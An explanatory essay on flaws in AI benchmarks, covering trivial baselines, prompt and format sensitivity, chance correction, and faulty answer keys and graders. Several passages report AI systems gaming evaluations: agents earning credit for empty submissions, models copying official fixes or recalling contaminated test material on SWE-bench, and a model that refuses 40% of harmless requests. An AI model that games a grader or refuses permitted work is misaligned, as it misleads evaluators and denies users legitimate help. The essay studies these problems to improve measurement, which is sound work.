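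Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests agents on invented medical data, and one of its worlds contains no drug targets. An agent that proposes none there earns 15 points for restraint, but six of the eight attempts that earned those points had submitted nothing at all. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading it. The harness marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

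A trivial strategy can also be a short program. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Claude and Kimi had both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the choice of model hardly affected the score. The grader mainly checked the form of the submission, and an empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. After the researchers made the models do the scaffold's work and based the grade on the records collected, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

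### Safety tests with only one kind of case

A test with only harmful requests has the same flaw as a test with only primes. A model that refuses everything scores 100%. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 2%. A scores higher on the harmful requests alone, but its balanced accuracy is 79.5% and B's is 96.5%, so B is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

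Balanced accuracy doesn't settle which model is safer to release, because it treats the two error rates as equally important, and one answered request for help with a weapon may matter more than thousands of needless refusals. Evaluators should publish both rates so that people can weigh the errors themselves. The harmless requests should include some that sound harmful (hard negatives), such as how to kill a process on a computer, because almost any model will answer a question about the weather.

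Tests that contain only cases where a behaviour should occur have a similar problem. If every document in a test contains fraud, a model that reports fraud everywhere gets full marks. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests of when Claude should search the web. Testing only questions that need a search could produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test.

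The error can also hide a dangerous ability. If a test of flaw-finding contains only vulnerable code, an update that makes the model less likely to report a flaw will look like a loss of hacking skill. The model may be just as capable when asked in a different way, as GPT-4 was with the faux pas stories.

Even a balanced test can make a monitor for rare events look better than it is. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 99%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. Ding and colleagues recommend capping the false alarm rate at a level people can handle and reporting the share of real cases missed. With that rate capped at 0.5%, StarCoder2 missed 69% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, although its accuracy on that test was 96%.

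### Which baselines to run and what to publish

The answer key is enough to calculate the score for giving the same answer to every question. The other baselines should go through the same harness and grader as the models, because a fault such as giving full marks to an empty file shows up only when someone submits an empty file.

| Baseline | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| The same answer every time, for each possible answer | The correct answers are unevenly distributed |
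| Random valid answers or actions | The criteria are too easy to meet by luck |
| No action, or an empty submission | The grader gives credit for inactivity |
| A simple script with no language model | The scaffold does the work, or a shortcut exists |

These runs are most useful before the benchmark's release. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, ran a script that pressed random valid keys. The script met four of the criteria too easily, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped the other. They then ran the script 100 times, and it met each criterion in fewer than half of its sessions. It still averaged 31 on the overall score, partly because it always finished the experiment, so an agent that scores 35 has done only slightly better than random key presses.

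A perfect submission should go through the grader too. *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, feeds each task's reference answer back in and checks that it scores about 1, then submits a result with no analysis and checks that it scores 0. With both ends of the scale known, an evaluator can report how much of the distance a model covered:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

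*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) averages this figure across its tasks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a score of 56% becomes 29% after adjusting for a baseline of 38%. The adjustment makes it clear when a model does little better than the baseline, but it can't show which tasks the model passed.

This check requires three counts for both the yes-cases and the no-cases: the total, the number the model got right, and the number it declined to answer. These counts allow the hit rate and the correct rejection rate to be compared separately between two versions of a model. If both rates rose, the model probably became better at telling the cases apart. If one rose while the other fell, at least part of the change is a shift in the model's tendency to answer yes or no. Rewording the question, as Strachan and colleagues did, may show whether its ability changed too.

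## Vary the prompt and the answer format

Rewording one question raised GPT-4's score on the faux pas test from below the human score to perfect. Most published results come from a single prompt, so readers can't tell whether another wording would have changed the result.

An evaluator can change a prompt without changing the question by rewording the instruction, altering the layout, adding worked examples, reordering the options, or asking for a letter, a phrase or written reasoning. If a model tends to pick the first option when it is unsure, putting more of the right answers first raises its score. Asking for only a letter stops a model from writing out its steps. Models differ in these habits, so a single prompt can favour one of two equally able models.

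The order of the options can also mislead researchers who are trying to improve a model. Westerhoff and colleagues, who traced Polar's gain to better-formatted answers, also found that on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Polar's layer sequences had adapted to the position of the right answer rather than its content. Shuffling the options is an easy way to detect this.

### Very large effects in 2023

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence. The researchers kept the instruction and worked examples fixed and changed only the layout, such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it, or the brackets around an answer letter ("(A)" or "[A]"). For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the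 largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other model had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in another layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a significance test on one layout alone would not have revealed the problem.

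### How sensitive newer models are

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested newer models. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
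| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, which matters for predicting how a model will do with real users. But two professional evaluators are more likely to differ in phrasing and layout than in spelling, and those changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than 2 points. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score more, but it ran with minimal reasoning, and the models had to answer with a letter. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by tidying up their language.

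A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. That figure probably overstates the prompt's effect, because models with close scores can swap places by chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they couldn't separate the prompt's effect from chance.

Other recent results show very little sensitivity in strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained answer format. The leading models scored 97–99% in all three conditions, although scores that high leave little room for improvement. One small model seemed sensitive on a test of 77 questions, but the effect disappeared on a set of 1,037.

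*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models with four equivalent wordings that imitated different styles of clinical notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between a model's answers was 0.964 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.947 for GPT-5, while weaker open models varied much more. Together these studies suggest that rewording a clean prompt now makes little difference to a strong model that can reason before answering. The evidence is weaker for models that must answer immediately, and the studies predate the leading models of late 2026.

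### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how the models were evaluated. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They then compared conventional scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each written reply matched the answer key.

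On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 28 points under that rule and half a point with the judge. The rankings also varied less with the judge. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates, where 1 means that every template ranks them identically.

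| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

This is strong evidence against the conventional rule, which counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having it write an answer. Sclar and colleagues used the same kind of rule for their main results, so it may have caused some of the large gaps they found. When Hua and colleagues retested a chat version of Llama 2, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to under 2.

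However, the experiment can't show that rigid marking of written replies was the cause. On the multiple-choice tests, switching to the judge also meant that the model wrote an answer instead of rating the options. To separate the effects of these two changes, someone would have to score the same written replies with a simple pattern search. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional rule was applied to written answers and recognised equivalent expressions, results were already stable, even though the worked examples also changed from one template to the next.

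A model's average score can also stay steady across templates while its answers to individual questions change. People checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, and the model was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, it was right with some templates and wrong with others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variation in a model's marks into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of prompts under which the model gets question i right. Then

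total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance in a model's results has two parts. The first arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the result on some questions depends on the prompt. If a model always solves the same 80% of questions, the second part is zero. If it solves every question under 80% of prompts, the first part is zero and the second is 0.16. Both models average 80%, but an evaluator learns much less from the second model's failure on one hazardous task, because that model would solve the task under most prompts. In *Brittlebench*, the second part made up as much as half of the total variance for some models, though it also includes random variation between runs.

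The judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that if using a judge removes the benchmark's sensitivity to prompts, researchers still have to measure how much sensitivity the judge adds. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing a reply with an answer key, and ten questions is a tiny sample. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with people on ARC-Challenge, but less well on questions about stories, where answers can take many forms.

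### A letter or a written answer

A more substantial change is to ask for a different kind of answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they compared did worse than the original on commonsense questions, with a headline deficit of 3.0 points. It looked as if the models had forgotten old skills while learning new ones. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter, the deficit became an advantage of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the finding.

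They also withdrew other results after running a control:

| First result | After the control | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model 29.8 points ahead on one test | Lead disappeared | The scorer took the last option mentioned, even in an explanation of why it was wrong |
| Trained model 3.0 points behind on commonsense | 1.7 points ahead | The gap appeared only with long written reasoning |
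| Trained model 0.6 points ahead in mathematics | 1.1 points behind | Related AI models had produced the translated questions and the training examples |
| Reasoning in Greek 17.5 points worse than in English | 1.4 points better | The English questions were easier |

The letter-only format is a worse test for some problems because they need written steps. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. When the original model's score is already that low, the test can't detect a loss of logical ability.

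Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the training never removed the commonsense ability. Their test doesn't fully support this, because the letter-only prompt also removed the long reasoning. The trained models may do as well as the originals when they answer at once but worse when they reason at length. On the full set of 3,267 commonsense questions, the released version of the Alibaba model scored 75.8% with written reasoning, against 82.4% for the original. Counting only replies with the requested answer line narrows the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0. Even the smaller gap may be due to chance, since retraining one model with a different random seed and no other changes moved its score by up to 7.7 points. The 3.0-point deficit and the 1.7-point advantage are differences of only nine and five questions out of 300.

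Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of formats in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false statements, fill-in-the-blank questions and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of its test questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. For the larger GLM4-32B, the figures were 89.9% and 26.0%.

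The first figure greatly overstates what GLM4-9B knows. A model that guesses on true/false statements gets at least two out of three right half the time, so guessing alone gives a score of at least 50% on the "any format" measure. The 12.1% may be somewhat too low, because human checkers found that about 8% of the rewrites didn't preserve the intended answer.

The same study shows that a gain can be confined to one format. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its accuracy on the open versions stayed at 26.6%, and the share of questions it solved in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. Someone who tested it only with multiple-choice questions would have reported an improvement that people asking ordinary questions would not notice.

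### An audit of 20 studies of damaged models

Comparing tasks that use different formats has misled research on model compression. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by pruning (removing some of its weights) or by quantization (storing the weights less precisely). Researchers have reached conflicting answers about which abilities compression removes first.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) audited 20 studies of models under compression and other damage or stress. For each comparison of tasks, they recorded the answer format, the scoring rule, the chance level, the amount of damage, and whether the study had compared the tasks in the same format. Often the supposedly fragile task required a written answer that matched the key exactly, while the sturdy one was multiple choice, where guessing scores 25%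 to 50%.

Where the figures allowed it, they corrected for chance by calculating the share of above-chance performance that survived:

(damaged score − chance) / (original score − chance).

Du and colleagues gave the model Mistral-7B longer inputs. Its score fell by 34.2 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and by 20.3 points on the four-option knowledge benchmark MMLU. Guessing would score about zero on GSM8K and 25% on MMLU. After correction for guessing, the model had lost 48% of its performance on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, so its proportional loss was larger on MMLU even though it lost more points on GSM8K.

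Peiyu Liu and colleagues reported that adding five worked examples to the prompt raised a heavily compressed model's MMLU score from 3.7% to 26.1%, which is only about what guessing would score. The examples may have taught the model to reply with a valid letter without helping it find the right one.

When Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format, nine of the 13 task rankings they could recalculate shrank, vanished or reversed. Across all 20 studies, at least 12 headline conclusions changed in one of these ways. But Gromov and colleagues' finding that removing layers destroys arithmetic before knowledge held up when the knowledge questions also required written reasoning. The audit also confirmed the claims of *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, which had no ranking of tasks to correct.

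The auditors read some values off published charts, with errors of up to three points, and the audit supports the argument of their own experiment. The experiment is useful evidence on its own because they asked for the same content in different formats. They damaged eight models in seven ways and tested them on 16 tasks. The models had to choose among options, write only the answer, put it in JSON (a structured data format), or write it twice, separated by a comma.

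Wang and Bagci found that random damage to a model lowered scores sooner in formats that required more of the answer. They estimate from a fitted model that damage leaving 90% of the above-chance score for choosing an option leaves about 85% for a bare answer, 77% for JSON and 43% for writing the answer twice. When a moderately damaged model failed to write an answer twice correctly, it could still give the bare answer 69% of the time. Formatting failures explained only part of the difference, because writing an answer was still more fragile than choosing one when any reply containing the right answer counted as correct. Wang and Bagci recommend comparing abilities within one format, correcting for chance, and reporting formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

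### How many prompts, and which score to report

A dozen prompts is a reasonable start. Hua and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, scores varied about as much, and rankings were about as consistent, with 12 prompts as with more than 100. More prompts will add little if scores differ by only half a point across the first few, but if they differ by ten points, the evaluator needs to test more prompts or make a narrower claim.

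The evaluator should choose the prompts before seeing any scores. One way to do this is to list the acceptable wordings, layouts and option orders and sample from the list at random, which is roughly what Sclar and colleagues did with layouts. The evaluator also has to set the rule for rejecting a format in advance. Wang and Bagci dropped a task in a given format if the undamaged model earned less than 40% of the available points above chance. A similar rule would have excluded the letter-only logic questions.

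The choice of summary can decide which model wins. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions under three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 72% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Model B | 74% | 78% | 79% | 77% | 79% |

Model A scores higher on its best prompt, but model B has the higher mean across prompts. A test with only the first prompt puts A ahead by 6 points. Publishing the score for every prompt lets readers see these differences. The gap between the best and worst scores is also useful, but it tends to grow as the evaluator adds prompts, so it is hard to interpret without the number of prompts.

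For a claim about capability, each model should get the prompt that suits it best, because a shared prompt might suit only one of them. If the ability is dangerous, an attacker can keep trying new prompts and needs only one that works.

Each model should get the same number of candidate prompts and the same budget for finding its best one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Leaderboard positions shifted when one model got its best prompt and its rivals kept the default.

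The evaluator should also pick the best prompt on one set of questions and report that prompt's score on another. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average.

If a claim is about the model's behaviour on a particular prompt, that prompt should stay fixed. For example, a company that wants to know whether an update will break its software should test the exact prompt its software sends. If the claim is about behaviour with ordinary users, the mean over a sample of realistic prompts is more informative, and the sample should include prompts with typos.

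Testing an update with both the old prompt and each version's best prompt helps to separate a change in behaviour from a change in capability. If the new version scores 10 points lower than the old one with the old prompt, but matches it when each has its best prompt, the new version's behaviour has changed and there is little sign that it has lost a capability.

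## Look for correct work marked wrong

A grader can mark correct work wrong even when the model does well under every prompt and puts its answer where the extractor looks. These false fails tend to lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, because strong models produce more correct solutions that the grader can wrongly reject.

### Faulty keys, questions, tests and graders

Some answer keys are wrong. One MMLU question asks which of four things is a biotic factor (a living part of the environment) that could affect a population's growth. The key lists the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, so a model that picks the right answer, a sudden drop in animal food, loses the point.

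*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which reports this error, also gives an example of a question that leaves out information needed to answer it. The question is what Kramer's "self-referential book" might be about, and the options are a counter, a coffee table, a backpack and a bedside table. The answer is a coffee table only because of an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, which the question doesn't mention.

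Tests of computer code can be too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two, so a program that follows the instructions fails.

A language model grading answers can misjudge whether two of them mean the same thing. In *ENC-QA* (2026), a test of reading nautical charts, GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the human annotators' shared verdict on 6 of 93 answers. For example, it rejected "Buckeye Reef 2" when the answer key said "Buckeye Reef", although the annotators had accepted that answer. It also accepted "Big Island Passage" for "Big Island", which the annotators had marked wrong.

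### How false fails create a plateau

Recall the formula for a flawed grader, with p for the share of tasks truly solved, a for the false fail rate and b for the false pass rate:

observed score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If b is zero, even a perfect model scores only 1 − a. The false fail rate also tends to rise as models improve, because faults are often concentrated in the hardest tasks, which weak models would have failed anyway.

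Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. The 30 hardest have wrong keys, and no correct answer to them earns a point.

| | Truly solved | False fail rate (a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 sound tasks | 0% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 70 sound tasks | 0% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 70 sound and 25 faulty tasks | 26% | 70% |
| Model 3, after the keys are fixed | The same 95 tasks | 0% | 95% |

Progress seems to stop between models 2 and 3, although model 3 can solve 25 more tasks. Fixing the answer keys raises the score by 25 points with no change in the model.

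### The repair of FrontierMath

Some correct work seems to have been marked wrong on FrontierMath. Epoch AI released a repaired version on 12 June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest set. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* had reported a Tier 4 score of 35.4% for the model. On the repaired version, GPT-5.5 scored about 73%, while the models' ranking stayed similar. Could the repairs alone have doubled the score?

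Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that two of them are public and that scores cover the other 48. GPT-5.5's 35.4% is therefore 17 of 48. The repaired set has 43 problems, again with two public ones, so a score of 73% is about 30 of 41. The largest possible effect of the repairs comes from assuming that GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem and then solved every corrected one:

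| | Solved | Scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 17 | 48 | 35.4% |
| After dropping 7 failed problems | 17 | 41 | 41.5% |
| After 12 corrected problems become passes | 29 | 41 | 70.7% |
| Repaired version | about 30 | 41 | about 73% |

The repairs could explain at most about 35 of the 38 points. The remaining difference, about one problem, is easily within the variation between two runs. If both public problems were among the 12 corrected ones, the limit falls to 27 of 41, or 66%.

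But the maximum assumes that GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems, and it had solved only 17 (59%) of the 29 that didn't change. At that rate it would have solved about 7 of the 12 and scored 59% overall. So either the corrected problems were unusually easy for it, or it also did better on the unchanged ones. The runs may have differed in reasoning effort, although the prompt and token limits were the same for both versions. The corrected problems may well have been easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the review as AI-assisted, and an AI reviewer is most likely to notice a wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

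Scores on the unrepaired test had already seemed to be nearing a limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every available run of every model, found that together they had solved 57% of the problems, and estimated that even unlimited repeat runs would leave the total below 70%. About 58% of the problems later turned out to need no repair. The similarity between 57% and 58% is probably a coincidence, since those models must have failed some sound problems and some errors may not have affected the grading. Still, errors in the test could account for much of the apparent limit. As of July 2026, systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 89% on the repaired Tiers 1–3 and 83% on Tier 4.

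Mathematicians had reviewed the problems before release. In a second review of 35 of them, the developers found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions, a far lower error rate than the 42% eventually found. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve is also hard to check.

How to correct a score depends on whether the fault was in the grader or in the problem statement. In January 2026, Epoch AI found two other faulty Tier 4 problems. The grader for one was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded the stored solutions, and five model configurations gained a point. The other had a faulty problem statement, so the models had answered the wrong question and regrading couldn't help. Epoch AI instead gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, and two of them solved it.

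### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to pass hidden tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own fixes. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

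OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

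The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so if none of them could be passed, an honest solver could score at most about 84%. The best score was already close to that.

However, models passed some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had been in the model's training data. One of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

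To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have given answers away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The probe shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

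False fails lower a score and contamination raises it, so 80.9% is very hard to interpret. A model with that score that passed none of the 82 faulty tasks would have solved about 97% of the others. If it passed 31 of the faulty tasks from memory, it would have solved about 89% of the others.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in an audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken.

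The best score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. This seems impossible if about 30% of the tasks are broken, but OpenAI counted a task as broken if its result was unreliable in either direction. Some of the broken tasks had tests that barely checked the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The minimum number of passes on broken tasks follows from the counts:

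| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest possible score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was a weak test | about 30 | about 69 |

Weak tests account for only part of these passes. On at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', the top model passed despite some other fault. It may have guessed an unstated requirement or happened to choose the name a strict test expected. Some models also copied the official fix from the project's history. The 80.3% therefore includes both false passes and false fails, and nobody can work out the true success rate from that figure.

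### Wrong keys in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

In a December 2026 study, Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The researchers could determine whether the key was right for 63 of these questions, and it was wrong on all of them. The models' answer was right on 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

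One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already caught 34 of the 63 errors. It corrected 85 answer keys among these questions, so the 29 new errors bring the known total to 114, or 2.1% of the questions. A two-point error in a score wouldn't have mattered when models scored 60%, but it can exceed the gap between two leading models that score above 90%.

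Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, has far more errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested models on the text-only questions in both versions:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, repaired |
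|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

As with FrontierMath, scores rose a lot and the ranking of these models stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. The "revised questions" columns leave out questions where only the written explanation changed, since explanations don't affect the score. The ratio of the overall gain to the gain on revised questions implies that roughly a quarter of the scored questions had a new problem statement or answer.

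GPT-5.2 solved 52% of the revised questions after the repair, but only about 40% of the rest. One reason may be that the rest include the uncertain questions, many of which could be faulty. Another may be that AI models helped check the questions and suggest repairs, which would make errors more likely to be found in questions that models can solve. Some new answer keys may also be biased towards the models' answers, although human experts made the final decisions.

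### When the grader is weaker than the model

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The researchers edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a grader couldn't fairly mark against a single answer, such as requests for a proof. They then had two models grade the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's developers had trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini.

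| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with one grader and first with the other. Its score under Omni-Judge was lower by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter.

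Two mathematicians checked which grader was right in 100 of the 338 cases where the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, excluding 14 with a faulty question or answer key. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key had ½ + √93/6, which is the same number.

Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate covers only the answers on which the two graders disagreed. These were 8% of the total, so Omni-Judge was wrong and GPT-5 mini right on about 7% of GPT-5's answers. The totals imply that Omni-Judge failed about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini passed, and passed about 147 that GPT-5 mini failed. These disagreements mostly cancelled out, leaving GPT-5's two scores just one point apart, so comparing only the scores would have hidden nearly all of them.

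A better grader can still mark correct answers wrong if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete, infinite set of solutions. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct, while the weaker Omni-Judge marked it right. Both graders also penalised GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't answer problems whose diagrams were missing. Of 28 such replies, GPT-5 mini failed all 28 and Omni-Judge failed 27.

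### How to find the faults

Correct work marked wrong is quickest to find among the tasks that every model fails, especially if the models agree on another answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical exam questions that all 12 of their main models missed, flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same answer, and looked for recurring patterns. It also helps to give reviewers some questions that every model solved, because a reviewer who finds fault with nearly everything will flag those too.

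When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a reason to check the key but not to change it. On three medical tests in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong according to the keys, and on a harder test 79% were. Some of those keys may be wrong, but probably not most of them. Checking only the keys that every model disagreed with would have found only 34 of the 85 MMLU keys that experts had already corrected.

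Statistics can find some faulty questions on which the models' results differ. Strong models should do at least as well as weak ones on a sound question, so if three weak models pass and the two strongest fail, the question is worth checking. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* presents a method that measures how closely success on each question is related to success on the others and to the total score, then flags questions where the relation is unusually weak or negative. Stanford AI Lab reports that experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found up to 84% of them faulty.

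On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second after the faulty questions were revised. Most of the faults found in a sample of 100 questions were in the grading, such as marking "$4.00" wrong when the key was "4". These statistics can't flag a question that every model fails, because a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same. Evaluators therefore also need the list of questions that every model failed.

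Running the reference solution through the grader catches broken software and some bad answer keys. *GPBam* (2026), a German law exam for models, also submits a reference solution written for a different case, which should score badly. But a test can pass the reference solution and still be unfair. The official fix passes the test that imports `get_annotation` because its developer chose that name, while a correct fix that used a different name would fail. A better check is to have someone who hasn't seen the official solution write another correct one and submit that.

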